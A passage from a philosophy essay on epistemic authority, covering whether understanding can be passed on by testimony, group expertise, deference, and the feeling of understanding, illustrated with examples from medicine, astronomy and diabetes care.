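A medical student who sits in on the appointment wants to learn how the doctor reaches her answers. Popowicz's account suits this case well because it ties authority to skill in a practice of inquiry. He defines experts by the same kind of skill. Clinical medicine and laboratory virology are different practices, so the doctor and the virologist are both experts, and Denny isn't one in either. Popowicz's definition doesn't mention true beliefs, and he accepts that a skilled astrologer is an expert in astrology. He thinks this is harmless because expertise alone doesn't make someone an authority.

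An authority must be clearly better at the practice than the student and have the evidence and resources the practice requires. The student must think that the practice answers questions worth answering, and see that the authority is good at it. The authority then has the standing to tell him what to do, and her instructions replace his own ideas about how to do it. Popowicz compares this to learning to ride a bicycle, where a sensible learner puts his foot where the teacher tells him to, whatever he would have done otherwise.

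Suppose the doctor tells the student to finish taking the patient's history before thinking about a diagnosis. The student obeys, though he is sure he already knows the answer. The doctor's instruction preempts his own reasons about how to inquire, but he still has to use his own reasons to work out from the history what is wrong with the patient. Jäger's complaint that preemption removes the motive for seeking understanding has much less force here, because the instruction makes the student look at more of the evidence himself.

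Popowicz doesn't think an authority must be able to put her skill into words. A philosopher of science may describe scientific method better than any scientist, but on scientific questions the scientist is still the authority. A doctor who can't explain how she recognizes a seriously ill child can let a student watch her and tell him when he gets it right. He may become good at recognizing such children this way without understanding what makes them look ill, since neither of them may be able to say what it is.

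Popowicz thinks that people generally go to authorities for some access to the practice, and that someone who wants only the results is using the authority as a tool. This is true of the student but doubtful of the patient, who wants to see his mother and may have no interest in how virologists measure anything. Popowicz's view therefore fits novices better than laypeople.

### Dividing the work within a group

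One person rarely does research, advises the public and trains beginners equally well, but a public health agency can employ different people for each task. Croce, in *For a Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, extends the research account of expertise to groups. On this account, a group is a collective expert in a field if it has more true beliefs about the field than most people and groups do, and research-oriented abilities such as open-mindedness and intellectual courage.

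Croce argues that a group can know something that none of its members knows. In his example, engineers test a material for drones. Each does one part of the test and enters the results into a computer, which combines them and reliably predicts that the material is resilient enough. Croce thinks the team knows this because its members are jointly committed to the project and to accepting its results, even though no single engineer knows it. He points out that much of science now works this way, and that only a few members of a large team may know its conclusion when the team publishes it.

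A group can also have abilities that its members lack. Croce follows Miranda Fricker, who holds that a group has a virtue if its members jointly commit to the virtue's motive or goal and the group reliably achieves it. He imagines biologists who take a public stand against anti-vaccination campaigners. Some draft a statement explaining their research to a wide audience, others work out how to answer political attacks, and the rest seek their institution's support. The team shows courage even if no member is especially brave alone.

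Croce separates groups that can advance a discipline from groups that help laypeople, and suggests that policy makers could use the distinction when deciding which to support. He doesn't describe a single group that does both, but the biologists' division of labour shows how an agency might. Its virologists can measure how long people shed the virus while its writers and telephone advisers deal with the public. The solitary virologist would fit in well there, as long as one of the writers can get an explanation from her.

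An agency that presents a single view can hide how its experts reached agreement. Wright notes that Norwegian and Swedish expert commissions often report a consensus, and that the value of presenting one can pressure members to give in. If three virologists on a committee of twelve did the thinking and the other nine went along, the public will give the report more weight than it deserves. The agency could reduce this risk by asking each member for a written view before they meet, and then letting them argue.

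Croce sets understanding aside in this paper because he thinks extending it to groups is complicated, and he uses the simpler condition about true beliefs instead. This matters for an agency that wants to explain its advice as well as issue it. The engineers' computer can combine their results into a true prediction that the team can pass on, even if none of them sees how the results fit together. But if nobody at the agency sees why the measurements support ten days, the telephone adviser can't explain this to the patient or tell him whether the garden makes a difference.

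## Whether understanding can be passed on by telling

Suppose the agency does have someone who sees why the measurements support ten days, and the patient calls her. She can tell him how long to wait, and if he trusts her, he will know it too. Philosophers disagree about whether she can also pass on her understanding of the reason by telling him. If she can't, an authority of understanding has to do something other than tell people things.

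### Why many philosophers think it can't

Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, calls it the standard view that understanding cannot be passed on by telling. Zagzebski takes this view in *On Epistemology* (2008). She says that a person can get knowledge by believing someone, but that nobody can give another person understanding. In her view, each person's own mind has to do the work of understanding, and a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce it and hope that the student will acquire it too.

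Boyd (2017) quotes her in *Testifying Understanding* before arguing against her, and also quotes an example from Duncan Pritchard's 2010 work on the value of knowledge. Pritchard imagines that his house has burned down and his young son asks why. He tells the boy that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy believes him but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

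Alison Hills has the most detailed account of what the boy is missing. In a 2009 article, she says that someone who understands why a thing is so can treat the explanation as the reason for it, and doesn't merely believe or know that it is the reason. In *Understanding Why* (2016), she says that such a person has the relation between the fact and its explanation under his control. He can:

1. follow an explanation of the fact that someone else gives;
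2. explain the fact in his own words;
3. conclude from the explanation that the fact holds, or probably holds;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, from a similar explanation;
5. give the right explanation when he hears the fact;
6. give the right explanation when he hears a similar fact.

Someone can be told the explanation without gaining these abilities. The boy can repeat that the wiring was faulty, but if a neighbour's house burned down because of an overloaded socket, he wouldn't see that the two fires had much in common.

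### The tilt of the Earth

A teacher tells a pupil that the Earth has seasons because its axis is tilted. She is right, and he believes her. If he remembers the sentence, he already has some of Hills's abilities, or something that looks like them. When someone asks him why there are seasons, he says that it's the tilt. He may even manage other planets. Mars leans about as much as the Earth does, so he expects it to have seasons, and if he hears that Jupiter has almost none, he guesses that Jupiter stands nearly upright. He can also say that there would be no seasons if the Earth had no tilt, which is nearly right. (The Earth's distance from the Sun varies a little over the year, so there would still be a slight change.)

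To do all this, he only needs the rule that planets that lean have seasons. The rule is no help if someone asks him why it is summer in Australia in December. To answer that, he has to see that the axis points in the same direction throughout the Earth's orbit, so the northern half leans towards the Sun in June and away from it in December, while the southern half does the opposite. He also has to see that the half leaning towards the Sun gets more light because the Sun climbs higher and stays up longer there.

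He may also fill the gap with a mistake. Many people think that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun, and a pupil who believes this may suppose that the tilt brings his half of the Earth closer. He will then get the question about Australia right, because its half would be closer in December. But the tilt can't bring any place closer by more than the width of the Earth, which is under 13,000 km, and the Sun is about 150 million km away. The whole Earth is also about 5 million km closer to the Sun in early January than in early July. Hills can say that this pupil doesn't understand the seasons, since on her account understanding requires the right explanation. But his teacher won't find this out unless she gets him to explain the seasons in his own words, or asks a question his theory can't answer, such as why summer days are longer.

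The quibble about the chef comes up again here, because the teacher could tell him more. If she explained the fixed direction of the axis, the height of the Sun and the length of the day, he would probably understand the seasons much better. But he might believe every sentence and still not see how these facts together explain the seasons.

Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, recalls going to undergraduate lectures on anomalous monism, Donald Davidson's theory of how mental events relate to physical ones. She listened carefully and believed what she heard, trusting a professor who understood the theory very well. But she understood it herself only after going home and drawing several diagrams.

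Gordon uses such cases against the principle that if a speaker understands a subject, and a hearer believes what she says about it and has no good reason to doubt it, then the hearer understands it too. The matching principle about knowledge is plausible enough that the philosopher Jennifer Lackey needed a strange case to attack it. In her case, Bill is so obsessed with his neighbour Jill that he would believe her whatever the evidence. When she truthfully tells him that she saw an orca, he believes it but arguably doesn't know it. The principle about understanding has ordinary counterexamples, since many students trust their teachers but don't understand what they are taught.

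### Boyd's easy cases

Croce borrowed the distinction between information and grasping from Boyd, who agrees that one person can't grasp something for another. But Boyd claims that in easy cases, making sense of the words is enough for a hearer to grasp the connections.

One of Boyd's examples is the early video game Pong. If someone tells you to move the paddle to hit the square, and you have seen a video game before, you understand how to play. He calls this easy understanding. Other things are easy to understand only for particular people. Suppose an experienced boxer who has only fought right-handers is told that fighting a left-hander is just the same, except that you counter the left instead of the right. She understands at once what to do, while a beginner would have to work it out or practise. Boyd says she can "slot in" the new information among connections she already grasps.

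The same happens with planets. An astronomer who is told that a newly discovered planet lies on its side will see immediately that its poles have very long days and nights, while the pupil will at best conclude that it has seasons.

Boyd's main argument is a comparison with knowledge. Someone who learns something from testimony also has to do a little work, since he must have the right concepts, make sense of the sentence and be suitably alert to whether the speaker is trustworthy. No one concludes from this that testimony can't give him knowledge. If an easy case of understanding takes no more work than this, Boyd sees no reason to say that testimony can't give understanding either. He concludes that when telling fails, it is because the subject is hard for that hearer, not because understanding in general can't come from testimony.

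He also considers whether some other feature of understanding, such as its relation to truth, could prevent it from being passed on by telling. Even if Elgin is right that falsehoods can contribute to understanding, this can't settle the question, because testimony gives people both belief, which can be false, and knowledge, which can't.

A critic could object that the easy cases aren't understanding. Pritchard thinks understanding is a strong kind of achievement, one that requires overcoming a significant obstacle or using a significant ability, and learning Pong from one sentence hardly qualifies. Boyd answers with Pritchard's own example of the golfer Tiger Woods, whose long putts are easy for him but still achievements, because he is using an ability that took years to build. The boxer also uses such an ability. So even if Boyd conceded that the Pong case isn't understanding, he could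 still rely on the cases involving experts.

This answer nearly concedes the point, however. The astronomer can see what follows from the planet's position because of her years of study, and Boyd credits her for that. Zagzebski could say that the speaker supplied one missing fact and that the astronomer achieved the understanding herself, mostly through that earlier study. Boyd can reply that every hearer brings something to testimony, even when he gains only knowledge. But the pupil brings enough to know that the tilt causes the seasons, and not enough to understand how. So understanding often requires more of the hearer than knowledge does, and Boyd agrees that it does in difficult cases. He and Zagzebski would make the same predictions about the pupil and the astronomer, but they differ about how to describe what the astronomer got from the speaker.

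### Whether understanding consists of abilities

Boyd and Zagzebski both assume that a hearer has to do the grasping himself. Many who hold the standard view explain this by saying that grasping is an ability. Malfatti compares it to swimming. Someone can listen to a full account of backstroke and believe all of it, but he won't be able to swim until he gets in the water.

Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, calls those who hold the standard view pessimists and their opponents optimists. He rejects five arguments for pessimism, including the argument from abilities. He grants for the sake of argument that people can't pass on abilities by telling, but he thinks the abilities Hills lists result from understanding and are not part of it. For example, you can give a good explanation of climate change because you understand why it is happening. Knowledge also brings abilities, such as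 the ability to draw obvious conclusions from what you know, and people can still pass knowledge on.

Even if Hazlett is right about which comes first, that doesn't help the pupil much. To understand the seasons, the pupil must be able to say something about what would happen if the tilt were different and why the hemispheres differ. The teacher's sentence about the tilt didn't leave him able to do this.

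Hazlett also doubts Hills's view that acquiring an ability always takes practice. He learned from the chef Jacques Pépin how to tell whether meat is done. If you lightly touch your thumb with your index finger, the muscle at the base of the thumb feels like rare meat, and it gets firmer, like meat cooking, as you add the other fingers. A reader who has never tried this on a steak can now do it. The example is good, but it works because the reader can already press things and compare how they feel, which makes the test easy to learn in Boyd's sense. Backstroke isn't easy in that sense for someone who has never been in water.

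According to Hazlett, Grimm says explicitly that understanding is an ability, as the pessimists do, but rejects their conclusion and argues that at least some understanding can pass from one person to another. To be consistent, he must also think that some abilities can be passed on. Pépin's reader shows how that might happen in a simple case.

The argument that understanding takes more effort than knowledge has the same limits. *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?* (Malfatti 2020) lists it among three arguments for the standard view. Hazlett points out that someone who comes home to a shredded pillow and finds the dog chewing a piece of it immediately understands what happened. By contrast, a layperson may have to work hard to learn a single fact from an expert, because he must interpret a technical sentence and decide whether to trust her.

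### Taking connections on trust

Hazlett also objects that pessimists picture testimony too simply, as a speaker stating something and a hearer believing it. People also explain things, often with comparisons, examples and questions from the hearer. Alfred Hitchcock is said to have explained suspense by contrasting a bomb under a table that explodes, which is only a surprise, with a bomb that doesn't. People tell stories too, which a speaker at Oxford's Jowett Society (2022) argued can communicate understanding as well as knowledge.

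Hazlett argues that such exchanges are still testimony because they can have its usual features. Someone who believes something on a historian's word will give up the belief if the historian turns out to be a fraud, can refer anyone who asks for evidence to her, and can blame her if the belief turns out to be wrong. Hazlett thinks the same can be true of someone who understands something because of another person's explanation.

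A pupil's understanding of the seasons depends only partly on his teacher's authority. Suppose she shows him how the seasons work by carrying a tilted orange round a lamp, and he later finds out that she knows no astronomy. He should now doubt that the Earth's axis is tilted and that it always points the same way. But he has no reason to doubt that a tilted ball carried round a lamp gets more light first on one half and then on the other, because he saw it. If a friend asks how he knows about the axis, he can refer the friend to his teacher. If the friend asks why the tilt would make the two halves differ, he should be able to answer, and if he can only say "ask my teacher", he doesn't understand it. He could still blame her for a mistaken explanation, though, if she had told him that the tilt causes summer by bringing his half closer to the Sun.

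Hills would presumably deny that a person understands something if he has taken even the connections on trust, because he doesn't have them under his control. Malfatti's own account is more open to such understanding. She thinks of a person's mind as a web of pieces of information and the relations between them, and to understand a phenomenon is to fit it into this web. A person can learn these relations from others too, for example by being told that one thing always follows from another.

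Malfatti's account has some merit, because everyone's understanding includes connections taken on trust. The teacher may have no idea why light warms the ground and still understand the seasons fairly well. Similarly, the pupil could take her word that the ground gets warmer when the Sun is higher, and work out for himself why July is warmer than January in Paris. If he can't use the connection, he has only learned another sentence. Telling him the next connection doesn't solve this, because he would have to use that one too. So people can take some connections on trust, but they have to use them for themselves.

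Malfatti's account also explains why the same words help one person more than another. Something may fail to fit into a person's web of beliefs because he couldn't have expected it from them, because it contradicts one of them, or because it isn't connected with any of them. The pupil's belief about the tilt is unconnected, so he needs to hear how the tilt affects the light. Another pupil thinks that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun, and has just learned that Australians celebrate Christmas in summer. These beliefs conflict, so he first has to give up his idea about distance.

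### What people mean by passing something on

Some of the disagreement is about what "passing on" understanding means. Everyone, including Zagzebski, agrees that a hearer can end up understanding because he listened to someone. But hearers often don't gain understanding simply by believing the speaker, as Gordon's classroom cases show and Boyd agrees. Hazlett tries to avoid this confusion by asking whether people can pass on understanding in the same sense as knowledge of facts. Even so, some views are hard to classify. Malfatti and Findl, in *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, argue, against the standard view, that people can pass on understanding, but under conditions that differ significantly from those for knowledge, so they might count as pessimists by Hazlett's test.

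Gordon and Hazlett also use the word "testimony" differently. Gordon cites Katherine Hawley's remark that even generous accounts of testimony cover only statements, not questions or instructions. Hazlett includes explanations in which the speaker and listener question each other. Gordon and Hazlett could agree about what the pupil learned from the lesson with the orange, and Gordon might still deny that the lesson was strictly testimony.

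Jäger and Malfatti add that a speaker can pass on only understanding she has herself. They imagine a young child who says that humans evolved from hairy creatures that climb trees, and points to pictures of chimpanzees and gorillas. An adult asks, "You mean that humans evolved from great apes?", and the child agrees. The child has learned a useful name, so his understanding has probably improved a little. But the adult doesn't believe this is how humans evolved, so she hasn't passed on any of her own understanding. A professor of evolutionary theory does pass on some of hers when she explains to her 14-year-old how humans and apes evolved from a common ancestor, and which parts of the story are less certain.

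In another of Malfatti's cases, a teacher understands the theory that humans are changing the climate but thinks it is false. She teaches it as true anyway. She passes on her understanding of the theory, and her students also come to understand climate change itself, which she does not understand. So a person can be a source of understanding she lacks, although it would be odd to say she passed that understanding on.

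Whether understanding can be passed on by telling depends so heavily on what one takes understanding to be that the dispute is a poor way of finding out what it is. In *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, Croce (2020) argues that philosophers should therefore stop using the question of whether moral understanding can be passed on to support their favourite account of it.

### Who gets the credit

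Pritchard and others connect the question with who deserves credit for what a person knows or understands. In Lackey's example, a tourist named Jenny arrives in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower. She gets the right answer and believes it, so she knows where the tower is, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Pritchard holds that understanding, by contrast, is primarily the understander's own achievement.

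Jäger and Malfatti agree that understanding is an achievement, but say that an authority who helps someone understand deserves significant credit for it. Malfatti (2021) returns to the question of credit in *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?* Credit for a goal in football can be shared in a similar way. In the semi-final of the 2006 World Cup, Andrea Pirlo passed the ball through a narrow gap between German defenders to Fabio Grosso, who scored, and most people would give Pirlo some of the credit.

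Jäger and Malfatti are right that credit can be shared, and the authority's share depends on what she did. A teacher who spends an hour finding out what confuses a pupil and then chooses the right demonstration deserves more credit than one who mentions the tilt in passing to a pupil who works out the rest at home.

But it doesn't follow that the authority has passed on her understanding. A swimming coach deserves some of the credit for her swimmer's medal, but she didn't hand over the ability to swim fast. The grandmother who asked why no one was catching the fish under the yacht also deserves some credit for what the boy worked out, though she told him nothing about boats. So the authority can deserve credit whether or not understanding can be passed on by telling.

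Jäger and Malfatti also say that authorities are partly responsible both when people come to understand and when they fail to. If the pupil concludes that the tilt brings him closer to the Sun, the mistake is his, but a teacher who never asked him how he understood her sentence is partly to blame.

### What an authority should do

Both sides should give an authority much the same practical advice, which is to tell people things when the subject is easy for them and do more when it isn't. On Boyd's view, telling the astronomer about the planet gives her understanding, while on Zagzebski's it lets her produce that understanding herself. On both views, one sentence is enough for the astronomer but not for the pupil. To know whether telling is enough, an authority needs some idea of what the hearer already grasps, which is one use of epistemic empathy.

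If a person only wants to know something, the authority can state her conclusion. If he grasps most of the connections but lacks a few facts, or has the facts but also one misleading idea, an explanation is often enough for him to understand, provided it addresses his particular difficulty. A pupil who thinks the seasons depend on the Earth's distance from the Sun may gain nothing from a clear account of the Earth's tilt, because he will fit it into his theory. He would gain more from hearing that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January.

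Gordon looks for further methods in counselling, where one person often tries to help another understand something about his own life. Counsellors ask questions only a little beyond what the client already sees. They use open questions, such as "What was it like when your partner moved out?", to get him to reflect. A closed question, such as "Do you think your parents blame you for the failure of your business?", can make him consider a possibility he has been avoiding. They also ask what he would advise someone else to do in his position, which can get him past a habit of blaming himself.

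Counsellors offer interpretations tentatively, because a client who sees the counsellor as an authority may accept a wrong interpretation just because the counsellor sounds sure of it. Similarly, a pupil who trusts his teacher completely may stop thinking as soon as she gives him the answer. A teacher explaining the seasons may therefore do better to ask him about the seasons in Australia before she mentions the Earth's tilt.

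*Education and the Transmission of Understanding* describes the best teaching as teaching students to generate knowledge themselves, though it allows that teachers can also pass knowledge on. This aim suits a physics teacher, who has months with her pupils and wants them to handle questions she hasn't thought of. The agency's telephone adviser has only a few minutes, but she can still explain that infected people shed less virus as the days pass, and then ask the patient what he would do if his mother were having chemotherapy. If he says he would wait longer or ask her doctor, he has probably understood why the rule is ten days. If he only repeats the rule, she can try explaining it another way.

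## Whether a layperson needs understanding or only a true belief

The telephone adviser could also just tell the patient to wait ten days and end the call. If he does as she says, his mother is no worse off than if he had understood the reason, because he has only one decision to make and needs only the number of days to make it.

A man who has just learned that he has type 1 diabetes needs more than a true belief from his nurse. His body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so he will have to inject it for the rest of his life, and too much can make him lose consciousness. The nurse correctly tells him to take six units before the dinner he has described. But six units could be too much tomorrow if he eats half as much, or if he goes for a long run first, since running usually lowers blood sugar too.

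### What understanding lets a person do

The diabetic will face thousands of decisions that his nurse hasn't made for him. Kvanvig thinks understanding is useful for this reason. In a passage C. Thi Nguyen quotes in *The seductions of clarity*, Kvanvig says that organized thinking gives us a basis "to reason from one bit of information to another" that unorganized thinking doesn't.

A defender of true belief can answer that the nurse should just tell the man more. She could write him a table of doses covering five sizes of meal, four amounts of exercise and five ranges of blood sugar, which would have 100 entries. Accounting for whether he has been drinking and whether he is ill would bring it to 400. He could carry that on his phone, and a formula would be shorter still. But suppose that one evening he injects his insulin and then hears that dinner will be an hour late. The table has no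 entry for this. If he grasps that the insulin will start lowering his blood sugar whether or not he eats, he will have a snack.

Understanding may also help a layperson notice when an authority makes a mistake. Suppose he phones a doctor he has never met, who tells him to take his usual dose because she doesn't know he has just run ten miles. If he knows why exercise matters to the dose, he can see that she hasn't taken the run into account.

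The track-record argument counts against overruling a doctor, since a beginner who backs his own judgment against hers will usually be wrong. But he can question her without overruling her, by asking, "Even after a long run?" If his worry is unfounded, the question takes only a few seconds. So a little understanding can make a layperson better at questioning an authority long before he knows enough to disagree with her.

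Laypeople can also catch some mistakes without understanding the subject. Jäger reports checks from Thomas Grundmann, a defender of preemption. A layperson may find that other authorities disagree, that the supposed authority has contradicted herself, or that her claim conflicts with what specialists in another field have established.

These checks fail in some of the worst cases. Jennifer Lackey, a critic of preemption, considers people who grow up among white supremacists or terrorists. Such a person will choose his authorities by the standards he has learned, and he may sincerely judge them more likely to be right than he is. Nobody he trusts disagrees with these leaders, and their views may be consistent. Jäger's definition of an authority excludes them, as it excludes charlatans, but that doesn't help their followers.

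Understanding might help them if they had learned how to weigh reasons from someone outside the community. But people who learned this from the community itself may only become better at defending what it believes. The diabetic is luckier because he has a blood sugar meter. If his nurse has explained something wrongly, the readings will sooner or later give him a reason to doubt the explanation.

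An authority may also be dishonest. Lackey writes about predatory experts, who abuse people's trust. One was Larry Nassar, a doctor for USA Gymnastics who sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women. Nobody should expect his patients to have protected themselves by learning medicine. They needed people who understood medicine to listen to them and check what he was doing.

### Whether understanding is worth more in itself

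All of this makes understanding useful, but some philosophers think it is also worth more in itself than true belief. Part of their argument starts from a puzzle about knowledge. Zagzebski pointed out that a good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Similarly, a true belief seems no better for having come from a reliable source. So if knowledge is just true belief from a reliable source, it is hard to say why it is worth more than true belief. In a 2003 book, Kvanvig concluded that philosophers had overrated knowledge and should pay more attention to understanding. A person who understands has organized his beliefs, and Kvanvig thinks this adds value beyond their truth.

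Pritchard reaches a similar conclusion from his view that understanding is an achievement. He thinks achievements are valuable for their own sake, just as climbing a mountain may be valuable even if there is nothing useful at the top. Knowledge gained from someone else often isn't much of an achievement.

If understanding is valuable for its own sake, a diabetic who understands his illness has something worth having even on days when he needs no help with his dose. But it doesn't follow that his nurse ought to explain it to him, or that he ought to listen. Learning Portuguese or playing the cello may also be worth doing for its own sake, and learning about insulin leaves him less time for them. The argument gives everyone a reason to understand some things, but it doesn't establish which ones.

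The philosopher Ernest Sosa suggests that the answer depends on the kind of question. On questions of value, such as whether a painting is beautiful or a war was just, he thinks we want to see for ourselves why the answer is right. On practical questions we want correct information, and we defer to whoever has it. This fits many cases. A tourist looking for a museum doesn't need to understand the street plan, but he would be missing something if he admired the paintings only because the guidebook praised them. Kallestrup and Cavasin, in *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics*, find the division too simple. The diabetic illustrates one problem with it, because his questions are practical and he still needs to know why the answers are right.

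### Whether deference weakens a person's judgment

Someone who always defers might get worse at thinking for himself. Sarah Wright (2016) makes a similar objection to preemption in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues*. She thinks a person who lets an authority's belief replace his own reasons closes his mind to himself, and that this extreme reaction has more to do with intellectual vice than virtue.

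Jäger replied to her other worry, about closed-minded authorities, by saying that an authority who preempts can still learn from her equals and superiors. He added that Zagzebski doesn't require an authority to see herself as one, which means many authorities would never apply preemption to themselves.

None of this helps the layperson much, because he has many superiors. The diabetic's nurse, doctor and pharmacist all know more than he does about insulin, and if he preempts whenever one of them speaks, his own reasons will rarely count. Still, in his first week he has hardly any reasons to replace, so he isn't ignoring much. The danger grows as he learns. If after ten years he still sets aside everything he has noticed about his own body whenever a doctor gives him a number, he is ignoring good evidence, some of which the doctor lacks.

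Sarah Wright keeps a limited form of preemption for certain kinds of cases. Lackey objects even to this in *To preempt or not to preempt*, and concludes that nobody should ever believe preemptively. She thinks no general policy of adding one's own reasons to an authority's, or of replacing one's own with the authority's, is right even for a limited kind of case, such as when one disagrees with the authority.

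It is less clear that deference makes a person's judgment worse in general. A virtue such as curiosity or open-mindedness is a lasting trait, and a person can exercise it in one part of his life while deferring in another. An electrician who does whatever his doctor tells him may still think hard about wiring every day. Deferring well also takes some virtue, since a person has to admit that he knows less and judge whom to trust. So the argument about virtue works against people who defer about everything, but they are rare.

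### The cost of learning enough

Hardwig's point about how little anyone can check applies even more strongly to understanding. Suppose an ordinary person depends on authorities in a hundred fields and would need 40 hours to get a decent grasp of each. Learning them all would take 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work, and parts of what he learned would be out of date before he finished.

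Forty hours is far too few for many fields. Nguyen points out in *Transparency is Surveillance* that climatologists could never find the time to teach the public enough statistics, climatology and computer modelling for people to see for themselves how strong the case for climate change is. Nguyen also reports the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view that specialists now differ even in what they count as a good argument, so a well-educated expert in one field can't tell real experts from fake ones in another.

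An authority may also be unable to say what her reasons are. Nguyen's example is a paediatrician who sees at a glance that a baby needs immediate attention. She responds to its skin tone, movements and eye contact all at once, a skill that took her years to learn. She could name these signs to the parents, but they still could not see what she sees.

The climate example also shows that people can understand something at different levels. A person who can't assess a climate model can still learn in a few minutes that carbon dioxide traps heat, and that burning coal and oil adds carbon dioxide to the air. He then has some understanding of why the planet is warming, but he still has to take climatologists' word for how much it will warm, because that depends on the models. Many of the arguments about the time and effort that understanding takes show only that laypeople can't understand as much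 as experts do. But a layperson who stops early may not realize how much he doesn't understand.

### The feeling of understanding

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of how well people think they understand things. In the early ones, students rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zippers and flush toilets, on a seven-point scale. After writing out, step by step, how some of these work, they rated themselves lower. Ratings fell by less in similar tests on facts, such as the capitals of countries, and there was no real drop for procedures and film plots. The studies support the idea that people are especially bad at judging whether they can explain something.

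According to Nguyen, Zagzebski once claimed that we always know when we understand. The ratings don't strictly refute this, because a person who understands zippers may know that he does. But others feel equally sure and are mistaken, so a layperson can't tell from feeling sure whether he understands.

Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb reported in 2016 that people can feel they understand something without learning anything about it. In four experiments, they invented natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows without any source of light, and presented them to participants as new discoveries. Some participants read that scientists had fully explained the phenomenon and others that scientists couldn't yet explain it, but nobody read an explanation. Those who thought that scientists understood the phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher. This didn't happen when participants read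 that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. Sloman and Rabb concluded that people fail to separate what they know from what others around them know.

This finding matters for deference because a layperson who accepts a doctor's diagnosis may feel that he understands his illness when only the doctor does. But the finding doesn't show that he will act on that feeling. A person may say he understands how a rock glows and still call a geologist when something depends on the explanation.

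In a 2017 study, Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave laypeople real science articles, some written for the public and others for experts. After reading the articles for the public, people agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgment of them, and thought they had less need for expert advice than after reading the articles for experts.

The readers of the easy articles weren't necessarily worse off, since agreeing more with a well-supported claim is an improvement. But they could go wrong by taking the same confidence to a question the article didn't cover. Suppose the nurse tells the diabetic that insulin deals with the sugar in his food, which is clear and true but incomplete. A month later he has a stomach bug and can't eat, so he decides he doesn't need insulin and stops taking it. That could kill him, because his body needs some insulin even when he eats nothing.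 He would have been safer if he had only memorized "never stop your insulin".

In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues, including Sloman, asked people to explain how political policies work. Participants became less sure that they understood the policies and more moderate in their views of them. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated this work in three preregistered studies, published in 2021. Their participants also became less sure of their understanding, but they did not become more moderate. So trying to explain something does seem to show people the gaps in their understanding, but noticing those gaps may not change their opinions.

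In 2022, Nicholas Light and colleagues compared what people knew with what they thought they knew about issues on which scientists largely agree, such as the safety of genetically modified food. The people most opposed to the scientific consensus scored lowest on tests of knowledge and rated their own knowledge highest. People who already reject the consensus may have looked for material that made them feel informed, so this doesn't show that explanations turn people against experts.

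Nguyen suggests how a feeling of understanding can do harm. People have limited time to think, so they need some sign that they have thought enough about a question. He proposes that they treat confusion as a sign to continue and clarity as a sign to stop. This rule usually works well, but someone who wants to mislead people can exploit it by offering a view that explains everything easily. Such a person has an advantage over an honest authority, because she can choose what to say for its clarity, whether or not it is true.

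Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories. A theory on which all journalists and scientists are corrupt lets its believers immediately explain away any evidence against it, and each time they do so they feel that they understand the world better. He cites a flat-Earth believer who said the theory had made life and the universe feel more manageable. Nie (2024) describes a related danger in *The dark side of clarity*, arguing that when something seems clear to a person, the experience may compel him to believe it.

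Nguyen presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. He recommends that people become suspicious of ideas that are too pleasant and easy to use, as many already are of snacks that are a little too delicious. This advice is reasonable for sweeping theories of society, but not for every idea. A good explanation of why days are longer in summer is also pleasant and easy to use, and a pupil would be wrong to distrust it for that reason.

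A better precaution is to have people explain things, as Rozenblit and Keil did. The nurse can ask the diabetic what he would do if he couldn't eat, and why, and they will both find out what he has missed. She can also tell him what her explanation leaves out. If she had added that it covers only ordinary meals, and that he must call her whenever he is ill, the short explanation would have done him no harm.

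### Explaining under pressure

So far the authority has explained things because someone wanted to understand them. People also demand explanations because they don't trust her. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in 2002 that such demands make professionals less honest, since those who know that everything they write will become public may shade the truth. Nguyen agrees, but thinks the damage can go further. Experts often have reasons that only other experts can assess. If they have to justify themselves to everyone, he thinks, they will respond in one of the following ways:

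- they act as before, and invent reasons for the public;
- they give up actions that they can't justify in public terms;
- they start to aim at whatever the public can measure.

Nguyen takes an example from Jennifer Lena's history of the arts in America. Members of Congress accused the National Endowment for the Arts of wasting public money because plays it had funded sold few tickets. The Endowment could have answered that the plays were original or daring, but judging that takes expertise, while anyone can count ticket sales. An agency in this position might start funding only plays that will sell enough tickets, and eventually choose plays because they will sell.

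Nguyen thinks that trusting experts lets them use all their skill but also lets them be biased, careless or corrupt, and that every institution has to make some painful compromise between trust and scrutiny.

His best evidence concerns numbers that overseers use to reward and punish institutions. A patient who asks his doctor why she has chosen a treatment has much less power over her, but the same pressure can arise on a smaller scale. Suppose the paediatrician had to justify every decision to the parents in terms they could check, such as the baby's temperature. A very sick newborn can have a normal temperature, so she might send the baby home. It would be better for her to admit that she can't fully explain her judgment, and to say that she has seen many babies and wants this one in hospital now.

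Keren's argument helps separate demanding reasons from asking to understand. He thinks that trusting a speaker means lowering one's guard against her being wrong, which involves setting aside one's own reasons. On this view, a parent who won't agree to anything until he has checked the doctor's reasons doesn't trust her. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, and that a person can lower his guard without dropping it. He seems right, but a parent can also accept the doctor's decision completely and then ask her in the ambulance what she saw. He isn't checking on her, so she has no reason to give him anything but her real answer, however incomplete.

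### When an authority may withhold her reasons

An authority who thinks that an explanation would mislead someone may be tempted to keep it from him. Philosophers discuss this under the heading of epistemic paternalism. Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, takes over an account by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, on which one person acts in this way towards another if she

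1. interferes with his freedom to inquire as he sees fit;
2. does so without consulting him;
3. does so in order to make him epistemically better off.

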